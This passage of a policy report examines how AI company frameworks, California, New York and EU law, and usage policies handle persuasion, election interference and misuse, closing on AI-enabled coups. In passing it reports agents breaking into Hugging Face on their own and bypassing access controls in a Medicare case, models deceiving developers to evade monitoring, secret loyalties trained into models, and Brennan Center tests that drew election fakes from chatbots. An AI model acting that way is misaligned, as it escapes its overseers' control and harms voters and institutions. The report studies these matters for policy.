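Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues most forcefully against the decision. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. He infers that OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since he can find no other technical explanation in the framework. He partly accepts this requirement, because harm that people can address after it starts is less urgent.

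Mowshowitz objects that persuasion can prevent its own correction. People normally recover from a mistake by noticing it and deciding to act differently, and a sufficiently persuasive system could talk them out of both. It might also convince them that it was not especially persuasive. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has in mind the ordinary, reversible persuasion of today and is not taking future persuasion seriously. He doubts that society could cope with a model at the old critical level, and he wants OpenAI to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

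The experiments provide little evidence that such a system is near. If the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found continued, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best models in their study would be only about three points more persuasive. People also argue with each other, read the news and forget, all of which weakens the effect of a single conversation.

However, the trend comes from models available by May 2025 and conversations of a few minutes. It may not apply to a system that talks to someone every day for years, or to better training methods. OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity is a warning against relying on the current level of a capability. In April 2025 it said that none of its models had reached the critical level in any category. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had a threshold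 and a testing programme ready for cybersecurity, but its Preparedness Framework has neither for persuasion, so a model could reach the old critical level for persuasion without triggering any of the framework's restrictions.

Making persuasion a research category would address much of Mowshowitz's objection. OpenAI would only have to keep working on how to recognise a model that could do lasting damage, without pretending that today's chatbots can cause thousands of deaths.

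### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added harmful manipulation as a risk category and expanded its measures against misalignment. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* describes these changes but wrongly attributes the framework to OpenAI.

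Google DeepMind's manipulation category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company kept the requirement of severe harm but concluded that manipulation could meet it. This fits the plan by Shah and colleagues, who had already classed political persuasion by bad actors as misuse. The category is narrower than OpenAI's old one because a chatbot that wins ordinary arguments would not qualify. The two companies considered much the same danger in the same year and disagreed about whether it belongs in a framework for severe risks, so omitting it was a choice that OpenAI's focus on catastrophe did not require.

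### OpenAI's current position

OpenAI has since included election interference in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, where the thresholds for severe risk are different. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to "undermine democratic processes".

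OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of those but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach there "exploratory". It also repeats a version of its 2025 argument that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Monitoring can reveal many accounts working together in an influence operation, which no test of a single model would show. But like most defences against misuse, it does little about insiders, such as company leaders who train a model to favour one side. Testing the model before release, preferably by someone outside the company, would be more likely to catch this.

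OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early tests suggesting that Astra might reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new measures, which include stricter isolation of research systems, closer monitoring of models during training and stronger evidence of alignment. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring requires roughly 20 percent more computing. OpenAI did not mention persuasion in the announcement.

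OpenAI appears not to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. When it classified Astra in September, it still applied the framework and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for structured safety arguments before large training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for version 2 by early December 2026, so persuasion remains outside both its tracked and research categories.

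## How laws in California, New York and the European Union define severe AI risk

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its safety framework because it writes the framework itself, but it has less control over the law. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each defined the severe risks that the biggest AI developers must assess and report. The two American laws set far lower thresholds than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but they still leave out harm to democracy. The EU's definition sets no figures and includes harm to democracy, but the law gives developers a lot of room to decide what to do about it.

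### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with its main duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents.

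The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

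- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first item mainly describes misuse, but it doesn't require anyone to intend harm, so it would also cover a scientist who released a pathogen through carelessness. The third describes loss of control.

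The second item covers some misuse and some misalignment. An attack that caused enough damage would qualify if an agent started it without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or if a criminal set the agent loose and then ignored it. It would not qualify if the criminal supervised the agent closely. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved the main steps, so their campaign might not have counted even if it had caused billions of dollars in damage. A court would have to decide whether a few minutes of approvals amount to "meaningful" oversight.

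SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute, and from "lawful activity of the federal government".

SB 53's reporting rules are stricter for misalignment than for misuse. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such a model even if it has hurt nobody. No equivalent rule covers misuse, so a developer that catches a terrorist halfway through designing a weapon doesn't have to report it.

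### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced much of the original text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so everything above about misuse and loss of control also applies to New York's law.

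The differences between New York's law and California's are in enforcement. New York's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with the state and disclose their main owners. Its fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

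### The European Union's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. *Article 3* (European Commission) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". *Recital 110* (European Union), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example. Most duties for developers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

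The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but that a provider could expect of people. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.) Like Google DeepMind's definition, this definition depends on what the developer wanted, but it doesn't require bad intent. The doctor who trusts a chatbot's wrong dosage would be misusing it in the EU's sense if its instructions ruled out medical use.

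Since "society as a whole" is hard to turn into a test, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers who sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) must always assess four risks. Three resemble those on California's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and loss of control. The Code includes cyberattacks that a human supervises. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

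The fourth risk is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It can target large populations or people who make important decisions, using methods such as persuasion, deception and personalised messages. The Code says that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes. For each of the four risks, developers must set measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no such levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. OpenAI may have given the regulator more detail, since the Code requires developers to publish only a summary.

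Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and privacy, and risks from "concentration of power". The Code also lists senior management among possible insider threats to a model's security, and recommends checking training data for signs of tampering. Such checks could help expose a laboratory head who trains a secret loyalty into a model, as long as the checkers don't report to them.

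### The EU's separate rule on elections

Another part of the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a risk assessment before selling them in the EU. *Recital 62* (European Commission) says the aim is to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference" and to prevent harm to democracy and the rule of law.

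The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official title of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), gives its purpose as "simplification".

The rule applies only if people are directly exposed to the system's output, which excludes tools for organising a campaign internally. The system must also be intended to influence votes, judging by the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, argues that this makes it very difficult to bring any AI application under the rule. A company that sells a general chatbot and never mentions elections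 would probably avoid the rule, even if political parties use the chatbot to canvass millions of voters. But a party that builds its own canvassing system on the chatbot might become the provider of that system.

### A purge of the voter rolls

Suppose a governor running for re-election has a frontier model compare the voter register with purchased consumer data, guess who supports the opposition, and find an excuse to record those people as having moved away. Loyal officials then strike 60,000 eligible voters from the rolls. If half of them would have voted for the governor's opponent and cannot restore their registration in time, the opponent loses 30,000 votes, enough to change the result of a close election. Nobody is hurt, and the financial cost is mostly staff time and legal fees.

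Most people would call this misuse, and it is a clear case of insiders subverting democracy. The table shows what each law would require of the model's developer if the same thing happened in California, New York or an EU country.

| Law | Is the purge a severe risk? | Developer's duties before release | Developer's duties after the purge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | Publish any general restrictions on use; no need to assess harm to elections | None |
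| New York, from January 2027 | No | The same as in California | None |
| EU, for developers who sign the Code | Possibly | Consider risks to democracy and fundamental rights, and assess any that it finds to be systemic | Report within 15 days of learning of its model's involvement, if the purge broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

The purge falls far below the American laws' threshold for deaths and damage. Both laws count intangible property, but a court is very unlikely to treat a vote as property. The purge also has none of the causes the laws require. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, the governor's staff supervised it, and wrongly removing a voter is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

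The list of causes matters more here than the numerical thresholds. If the stolen election led to riots that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the purge still wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk because it isn't a listed cause. Lowering the threshold to a single death wouldn't change that.

The developer would still have to publish a report on its model, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. It might mention a ban on election interference there, but neither law requires one. Both laws also forbid misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework. These provisions would not normally cover a false claim about how strictly the company enforces its election rules, though such a claim might violate consumer protection law.

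The outcome in the EU is less certain. The purge is probably not harmful manipulation, because it stops people from voting without changing their beliefs. It might qualify if the office also used the model to fabricate evidence and deceive an honest election official. Otherwise, the developer would have to decide whether such purges are a systemic risk to democratic processes. It could reasonably conclude that they are not, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and an office can match names against a list without one. Using scattered data to guess how 60,000 people will vote is more likely to qualify, but older software can do some of that too.

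The EU's reporting duty is firmer, because the AI Act counts breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, even if nobody is injured. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to vote in European Parliament and local elections. In a national election, the clearest breach would probably be of data protection law, which restricts the use of information about people's political opinions. But a developer can only report a breach it knows about, and the office is unlikely to tell the developer about one.

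The high-risk rule on elections would probably not apply to the purge even after December 2027. The system's output goes to officials, and voters see only its effect. The office would also say the system's purpose is to keep the register accurate. The rule therefore fits a chatbot that tries to influence how people vote better than it fits software that removes voters from the register.

The EU and New York laws also differ on governments that develop their own AI. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, whereas New York's RAISE Act applies to a "person", defined as an individual or a nongovernmental body. A government office that trained its own frontier model would apparently have no duties under the RAISE Act.

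### The election laws that apply instead

The governor's office would still be breaking the law. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to maintain their rolls for federal elections in a uniform and non-discriminatory way, and states generally use the same rolls for their own elections. Officials can't run systematic removal programmes within 90 days of a federal election. Before removing a voter who they think has moved, they normally need the voter's confirmation, or must send a notice and wait through two federal general elections in which the person doesn't vote. Voters can sue, and federal civil rights law makes it a crime for officials to wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights. In an EU country, most of these protections would come from national election law.

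These laws apply whether the office uses a frontier model or a spreadsheet. They hold the people who ordered the purge responsible and normally require nothing of the model's developer unless it knowingly helped.

### What legislators and commentators said about the thresholds

In SB 53's findings, California's legislators explain only some of their choices. They express concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. They say they limited the law to the largest models to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too. They give no reason for choosing thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, or for leaving out elections, so we don't know whether they considered harm to democracy and rejected it.

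The definition changed as the bill went through the legislature. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier version with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version has a lower casualty threshold and includes serious injuries. But legislators also narrowed the bill, according to a later Assembly analysis, by adding exemptions, including the one for lawful federal activity, and by counting some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm.

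SB 1047's list of causes ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The catch-all might not have covered a bloodless purge, but a court would at least have had wording to interpret.

The RAISE Act's focus on catastrophe is unusual. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. On this view, a narrow definition leaves other harms to other laws, and the purge is a problem only if no other law deals with it properly.

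The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code also wanted to keep its scope narrow, although the AI Act's definition is broad. In a statement published with the Code, they say they wrote it for about five to 15 companies. They worry that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations will soon cover hundreds of models, and urge the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

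### For and against narrow definitions

With a narrow definition, developers know in advance what to look for. They can roughly estimate deaths and dollar losses, but harm to democracy has no agreed unit, and political opponents will disagree about whether it has happened. The governor in the example would say the office was removing people who had moved away. A company that risked a fine for misjudging such disputes might refuse all election work, including a county's honest request to find duplicate registrations.

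Free speech is another reason for caution, at least in the United States. If political persuasion counted as a catastrophic risk, state officials would supervise how well a company's product argues about politics. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it probably violated the First Amendment. This argument is much weaker against covering the purge, because striking someone from the voter rolls isn't speech.

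The argument from existing election law is stronger, since it already bans the purge and courts can order officials to restore the voters to the rolls. But a court needs evidence before election day, and much of that evidence may be in the developer's records of what the office asked the model to do. A state governor also has little power over federal courts, while a national government may have more. A law that leaves elections to other laws therefore offers the least protection where those laws are failing.

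The EU's experience suggests that a wider definition is workable but may not achieve much. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly assessment, argues that the Act may do far less for democracy than it promises, because many of its main provisions leave critical tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight. The purge illustrates this problem, since the developer decides whether the risk is systemic.

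American legislators could cover the purge without calling it a catastrophe. California already requires developers to report a model that deceives them, even if nobody has been hurt. It could also require them to report strong evidence that someone is using a model to remove eligible voters from the rolls. The existing reviews may not lead to this change. California's annual review, due to begin by January 2027, covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as catastrophic. New York's regulator can recommend any change to the RAISE Act, but its first report is not due until 2028.

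Legislators would also have to choose who receives the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's office, so in the example the developer would be reporting the governor's staff to an agency that the governor controls. The attorney general would be a better choice in both states, because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

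## Election interference in usage policies and in records of misuse

A governor's office that used Claude or ChatGPT to purge opposition voters from the rolls would break the company's usage policy, though it would not trigger the AI safety laws of California or New York. Anthropic forbids customers from interfering with any infrastructure used for voting, and OpenAI forbids "domestic election interference". Neither ban depends on how many people are hurt or how much money they lose. The companies' records of misuse also cover propaganda and political surveillance at length. The complaint that AI companies and legislators overlook harm to democracy is therefore fair when applied to OpenAI's safety framework and the two state laws, but not when applied to usage policies or records of misuse.

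### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules that took effect on 12 November. Four of the 15 sections of general bans in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* directly concern democracy. They cover disinformation, deceptive campaigns, democratic processes and surveillance.

The section on democratic processes bans sending voters or officials mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. It also bans material that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, election authority or news outlet. Users may not spread false information about candidates or voting procedures, disrupt the counting or certification of votes, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting.

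The section on deceptive campaigns is new, although most of the conduct it covers was already banned. Anthropic had found that propaganda offices, state-run media and private companies were using Claude to run fake accounts and fake news outlets, and its bans on this were scattered across several sections. The new section covers fake personas, hidden sponsorship, building tools for such campaigns, and planting material with a disguised source so that search engines and AI systems will repeat it. It applies the same rule to political and commercial deception, including newspapers invented by a government ministry and fake reviews posted by a shop.

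Under the surveillance section, users may not track people's movements, communications or associations without their consent, even by analysing existing data. They also may not use Claude for predictive policing or to identify content for a government to censor. An ordinary customer would violate this section by asking for a list of people likely to organise opposition to the government. A minister making the same request might not, because Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

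Anthropic has loosened its rules on political campaigning. It used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. In its 2025 *Usage Policy update*, Anthropic said this ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared that version with the new one and found that the new one also drops the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign can now apparently have Claude write to one voter about bus routes and to another about farm subsidies, as long as the letters are honest and the campaign obeys privacy law.

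This may make little difference to how persuasive campaigns are, since tailoring added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But a campaign can also use profiles to decide whom to discourage from voting, which can work without changing anyone's opinion. The new policy forbids such targeting only if the campaign deceives or intimidates people.

### OpenAI's policy

The only line on elections in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, and "demobilization activities", such as discouraging people from voting. The 2025 version had the same line. OpenAI pointed to these restrictions when it removed persuasion from its safety framework.

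In 2025 OpenAI banned automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. In the November revision, it replaced "decisions" with "actions", a broader term that suits agents, and listed transactions and submissions among them. It also set out when customers need its approval for national security and law enforcement work, and tightened its rules on using its models to train competing ones.

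OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale that openly or implicitly support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions therefore cover a campaign that generates 100,000 letters, even if everything in them is true, but presumably not a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up one speech.

| Conduct | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 |
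| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest campaign messages at scale | Allowed, unless automated messages hide their artificial origin | Banned |
| Honest messages tailored to each voter's data | No longer specifically banned | Banned if produced at scale |
| Fake news sites and fake supporters | Banned in detail | Banned as deceit, impersonation or election interference |
| Discouraging people from voting | Banned if it involves deception or intimidation | Banned |
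| Government tracking of its critics | Banned, but a government contract can differ | Unauthorised profiling banned; national security and police uses need approval |

OpenAI's ban on campaigning covers some conduct that is not misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because honest campaigning is not a harmful outcome. In January 2024 the company barred Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman running for president. The bot broke OpenAI's terms whether or not it misled voters. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, Delphi had made it for a political committee that supported Phillips.

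A ban on all large-scale campaigning has a practical advantage, since OpenAI doesn't have to decide which candidate is telling the truth. Anthropic's narrower rule allows honest campaigns, but someone at the company, or more often software, has to judge what counts as misleading in a political argument.

### What a usage policy can do

The companies enforce these rules by building refusals into their products, monitoring for suspicious use and closing accounts. Refusals work best when a single request is plainly bad, such as one for a forged letter from an election authority. They work much less well in a case like the governor's purge, where the office would ask the model to match two lists, estimate some probabilities and draft a routine notice. Monitoring can connect such steps across conversations and accounts if somebody is looking for the pattern.

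Anthropic has tested whether its models would help with election abuse. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes tests that included agents running campaigns autonomously, without the extra instructions and monitoring that Anthropic adds later. The same article notes that Google also relies on its policies for search, advertising and YouTube. Google can therefore act against deceptive material on its own platforms even if another company's model produced it.

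By the time a company closes an account, some harm has usually occurred. Anthropic has made it easier to act early. Rijo points out that the company used to threaten to suspend customers if it learned of a violation, and now it needs only to suspect one. It also added warnings as a milder response. But a campaign wrongly suspended a week before polling day can't recover the lost time, even if it wins an appeal.

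A usage policy has no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. After OpenAI barred Delphi, the committee reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Some developers attach conditions to the models they publish, but they cannot see how people use the downloaded copies and have no user accounts to close.

Anthropic's usage policy also doesn't restrain the developer. It applies to people who submit inputs to Anthropic's products, so it doesn't cover a laboratory head who trains a secret loyalty into a model. Only an outside authority, or rules that bind the model even against its developer, could do much about that.

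### An early record from news reports

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google collected about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by the misuser's goal and method. Attempts to influence public opinion were the largest group, at about 27% of incidents, ahead of making money from AI-generated content (21%) and fraud (18%). The most common methods were faking a real person's likeness and fabricating evidence, and most needed little technical skill.

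Influencing public opinion is broader than election interference, since people also spread propaganda about wars and other disputes. But after this study, it is hard to argue that misuse researchers ignored politics. Marchal and colleagues also described uses that broke no rules and involved no obvious malice, such as politicians using AI to address voters in languages they do not speak, without disclosing it. Whether that is misuse depends on whether one thinks the voters were harmed.

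These incidents come from a period when people mostly used AI to produce a picture, a recording or a piece of text. Companies have since found people using models to run whole operations.

### What the companies caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It devotes 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyberattacks, 30 to surveillance and 10 to biological misuse. Page counts reflect how much Anthropic had to report and are a poor guide to the harm each activity did. Still, this emphasis reverses the priorities of safety frameworks, which put biological weapons first and often omit political influence.

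The misusers included state propaganda institutions, suspected state-sponsored groups, companies that sell spyware, and politically motivated individuals. Some had built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. According to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), Anthropic shut down state-sponsored surveillance operations originating in China, Iran and west Africa, and warned that governments increasingly use AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

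The misusers used Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in only one case, which involved illicitly copying a model's abilities. Propaganda offices and secret police could evidently do what they wanted with weaker models. This supports OpenAI's argument that testing each new frontier model is a poor way to deal with political misuse. It also means a developer can't solve the problem by restricting access to its best model.

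OpenAI reported a similar case in October 2026. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives got past human editors, which is harder than posting from fake accounts. But we can't tell from the number of stories how many people read them or changed their minds.

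Governments that spy on dissidents at home are insiders, but Anthropic could still cut them off because it is an American company and they had no power over it. It would be in a much weaker position against a government that could regulate it, prosecute it or cancel its contracts.

### Why the records are biased

Records of misuse include only what somebody noticed, and some kinds of misuse are much easier to notice than others. If journalists discovered 50 out of 100 influence operations but only five out of 100 secret surveillance projects, influence operations would look ten times as common even though the two were equally common. Marchal and colleagues' sample probably has this problem, because people who make a fake video of a politician want the public to see it, while people who compile a list of dissidents don't. News organisations also prefer dramatic stories.

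Company reports have different gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their own models, including work that never becomes public, but they cannot follow an operation that moves to a competitor's model or a downloaded one. They find what their investigators look for, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The best-run operations may not appear in any record, and misuse by a company's own leaders will not appear if they decide what goes into the report.

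Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) avoids some of this by looking at ordinary use. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. In about 0.01%, people asked Claude how to vote.

The share of violations is reassuring but very uncertain. If it refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so a handful of missed ones would double it. The figures also seem to come from Claude's consumer app, and someone building a network of fake news sites might use the tools for programmers instead. The problem could be serious even at a low rate, because one competent operator can do more damage than thousands of people making crude fakes.

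### Tests of six chatbots

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether the companies' safeguards would stop misuse. Ahmed reports that in the first part of the study, they took false claims about elections from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, and put them to six popular chatbots. The claims were about rigged voting machines, mass fraud, voting by non-citizens and other topics.

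All six chatbots declined to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them, but they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio about elections, and every tool they tested produced something convincing. These included a picture of someone stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. Chatbots also failed to recognise the fakes in a further test, run after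 a Californian law began requiring companies to provide detection tools and data on where images came from.

The difference between text and images suggests that the weakness is partly due to a lack of effort. Companies have clearly worked on how their chatbots discuss election fraud, and they could do more work on images. OpenAI did, and when the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT consistently responded with cartoons, whereas earlier it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* explains that this leaves room for illustration and social commentary while making people less likely to mistake an image for documentary evidence.

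Two other products got worse. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one of the six companies had made real improvements. Their title slightly overstates these results, since Ahmed names only two products that had become more permissive.

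In *The Second AI Election* (2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the Brennan Center's study, and David Evan Harris also report tests of six popular models and conclude that people can easily bypass the models' election safeguards. They call on companies, legislators and civil society to respond.

The tests show that an ordinary user can get a convincing fake that breaks rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They don't measure how often people do this, or whether the fakes would fool voters who saw them alongside other news. They also don't cover monitoring, so a company might have noticed a real campaign that made hundreds of such images and closed its account. Ahmed recommends that companies treat elections as a sensitive topic, as they do weapons, and apply the same safeguards in every version of a product. He adds that the researchers got a reply from Grok that its rules did not list election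 disinformation, but a chatbot's output is weak evidence of what its developer's policy contains.

### The November 2026 midterms

Americans voted on 3 November, before either company's new policy took effect, so Anthropic's ban on personalised targeting still applied throughout the campaign. Any effect of dropping the ban will show up only in later elections.

Most of the evidence about AI's role in the midterms predates the vote. It shows that fakes were easy to make and that foreign operatives were active, although Iran's invented journalists wrote for outlets in many countries, not only for American voters. None of it shows that AI changed the result of a race. Finding out would require knowing who saw a particular message and how they would have voted without it.

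AI can also harm an election without changing votes. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories are part of the cause. If experienced officials resign as a result, the next election will be harder to run.

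OpenAI also helped protect the vote by giving state election authorities and registered voting system manufacturers free access to models for finding weaknesses in their own software.

Nine days before the election, news broke that Claude had accessed voter data in Georgia. *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) reports that the data were publicly available through the state's data hub, and that officials said Claude had not reached voter files or the registration system. In the Medicare case, by contrast, an agent reportedly bypassed access controls. Reading public data is not misuse in itself, but it would be if the user wanted to use the data to mislead voters about where to vote.

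## AI-enabled coups: when the misuser runs the company or the state

Usage policies do little to restrain the people who run an AI company or a government. Forethought, which researches how very advanced AI could change society, addresses misuse by these people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought thinks that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

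### Why rulers have always needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to hold the capital, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that this dependence naturally spreads power through society. It also helps explain why mature democracies rarely experience even attempted coups, although more than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Plotters in these democracies would need soldiers, who are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

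Smaller abuses of power also need helpers. In the earlier example of a governor who purges the voter rolls, officials had to strike off 60,000 names, and any of those officials could have gone to a judge or a newspaper. If an AI system did all the work, the governor would depend on far fewer people keeping quiet.

Forethought's argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development, hacking and persuasion, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that such systems were far beyond existing AI, but that many researchers and company leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

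AI is already replacing much of the human work inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, AI agents led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, but they review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Fewer people would therefore notice if a leader misused the agents, although replacing an army with AI would be a much larger step than replacing programmers.

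### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

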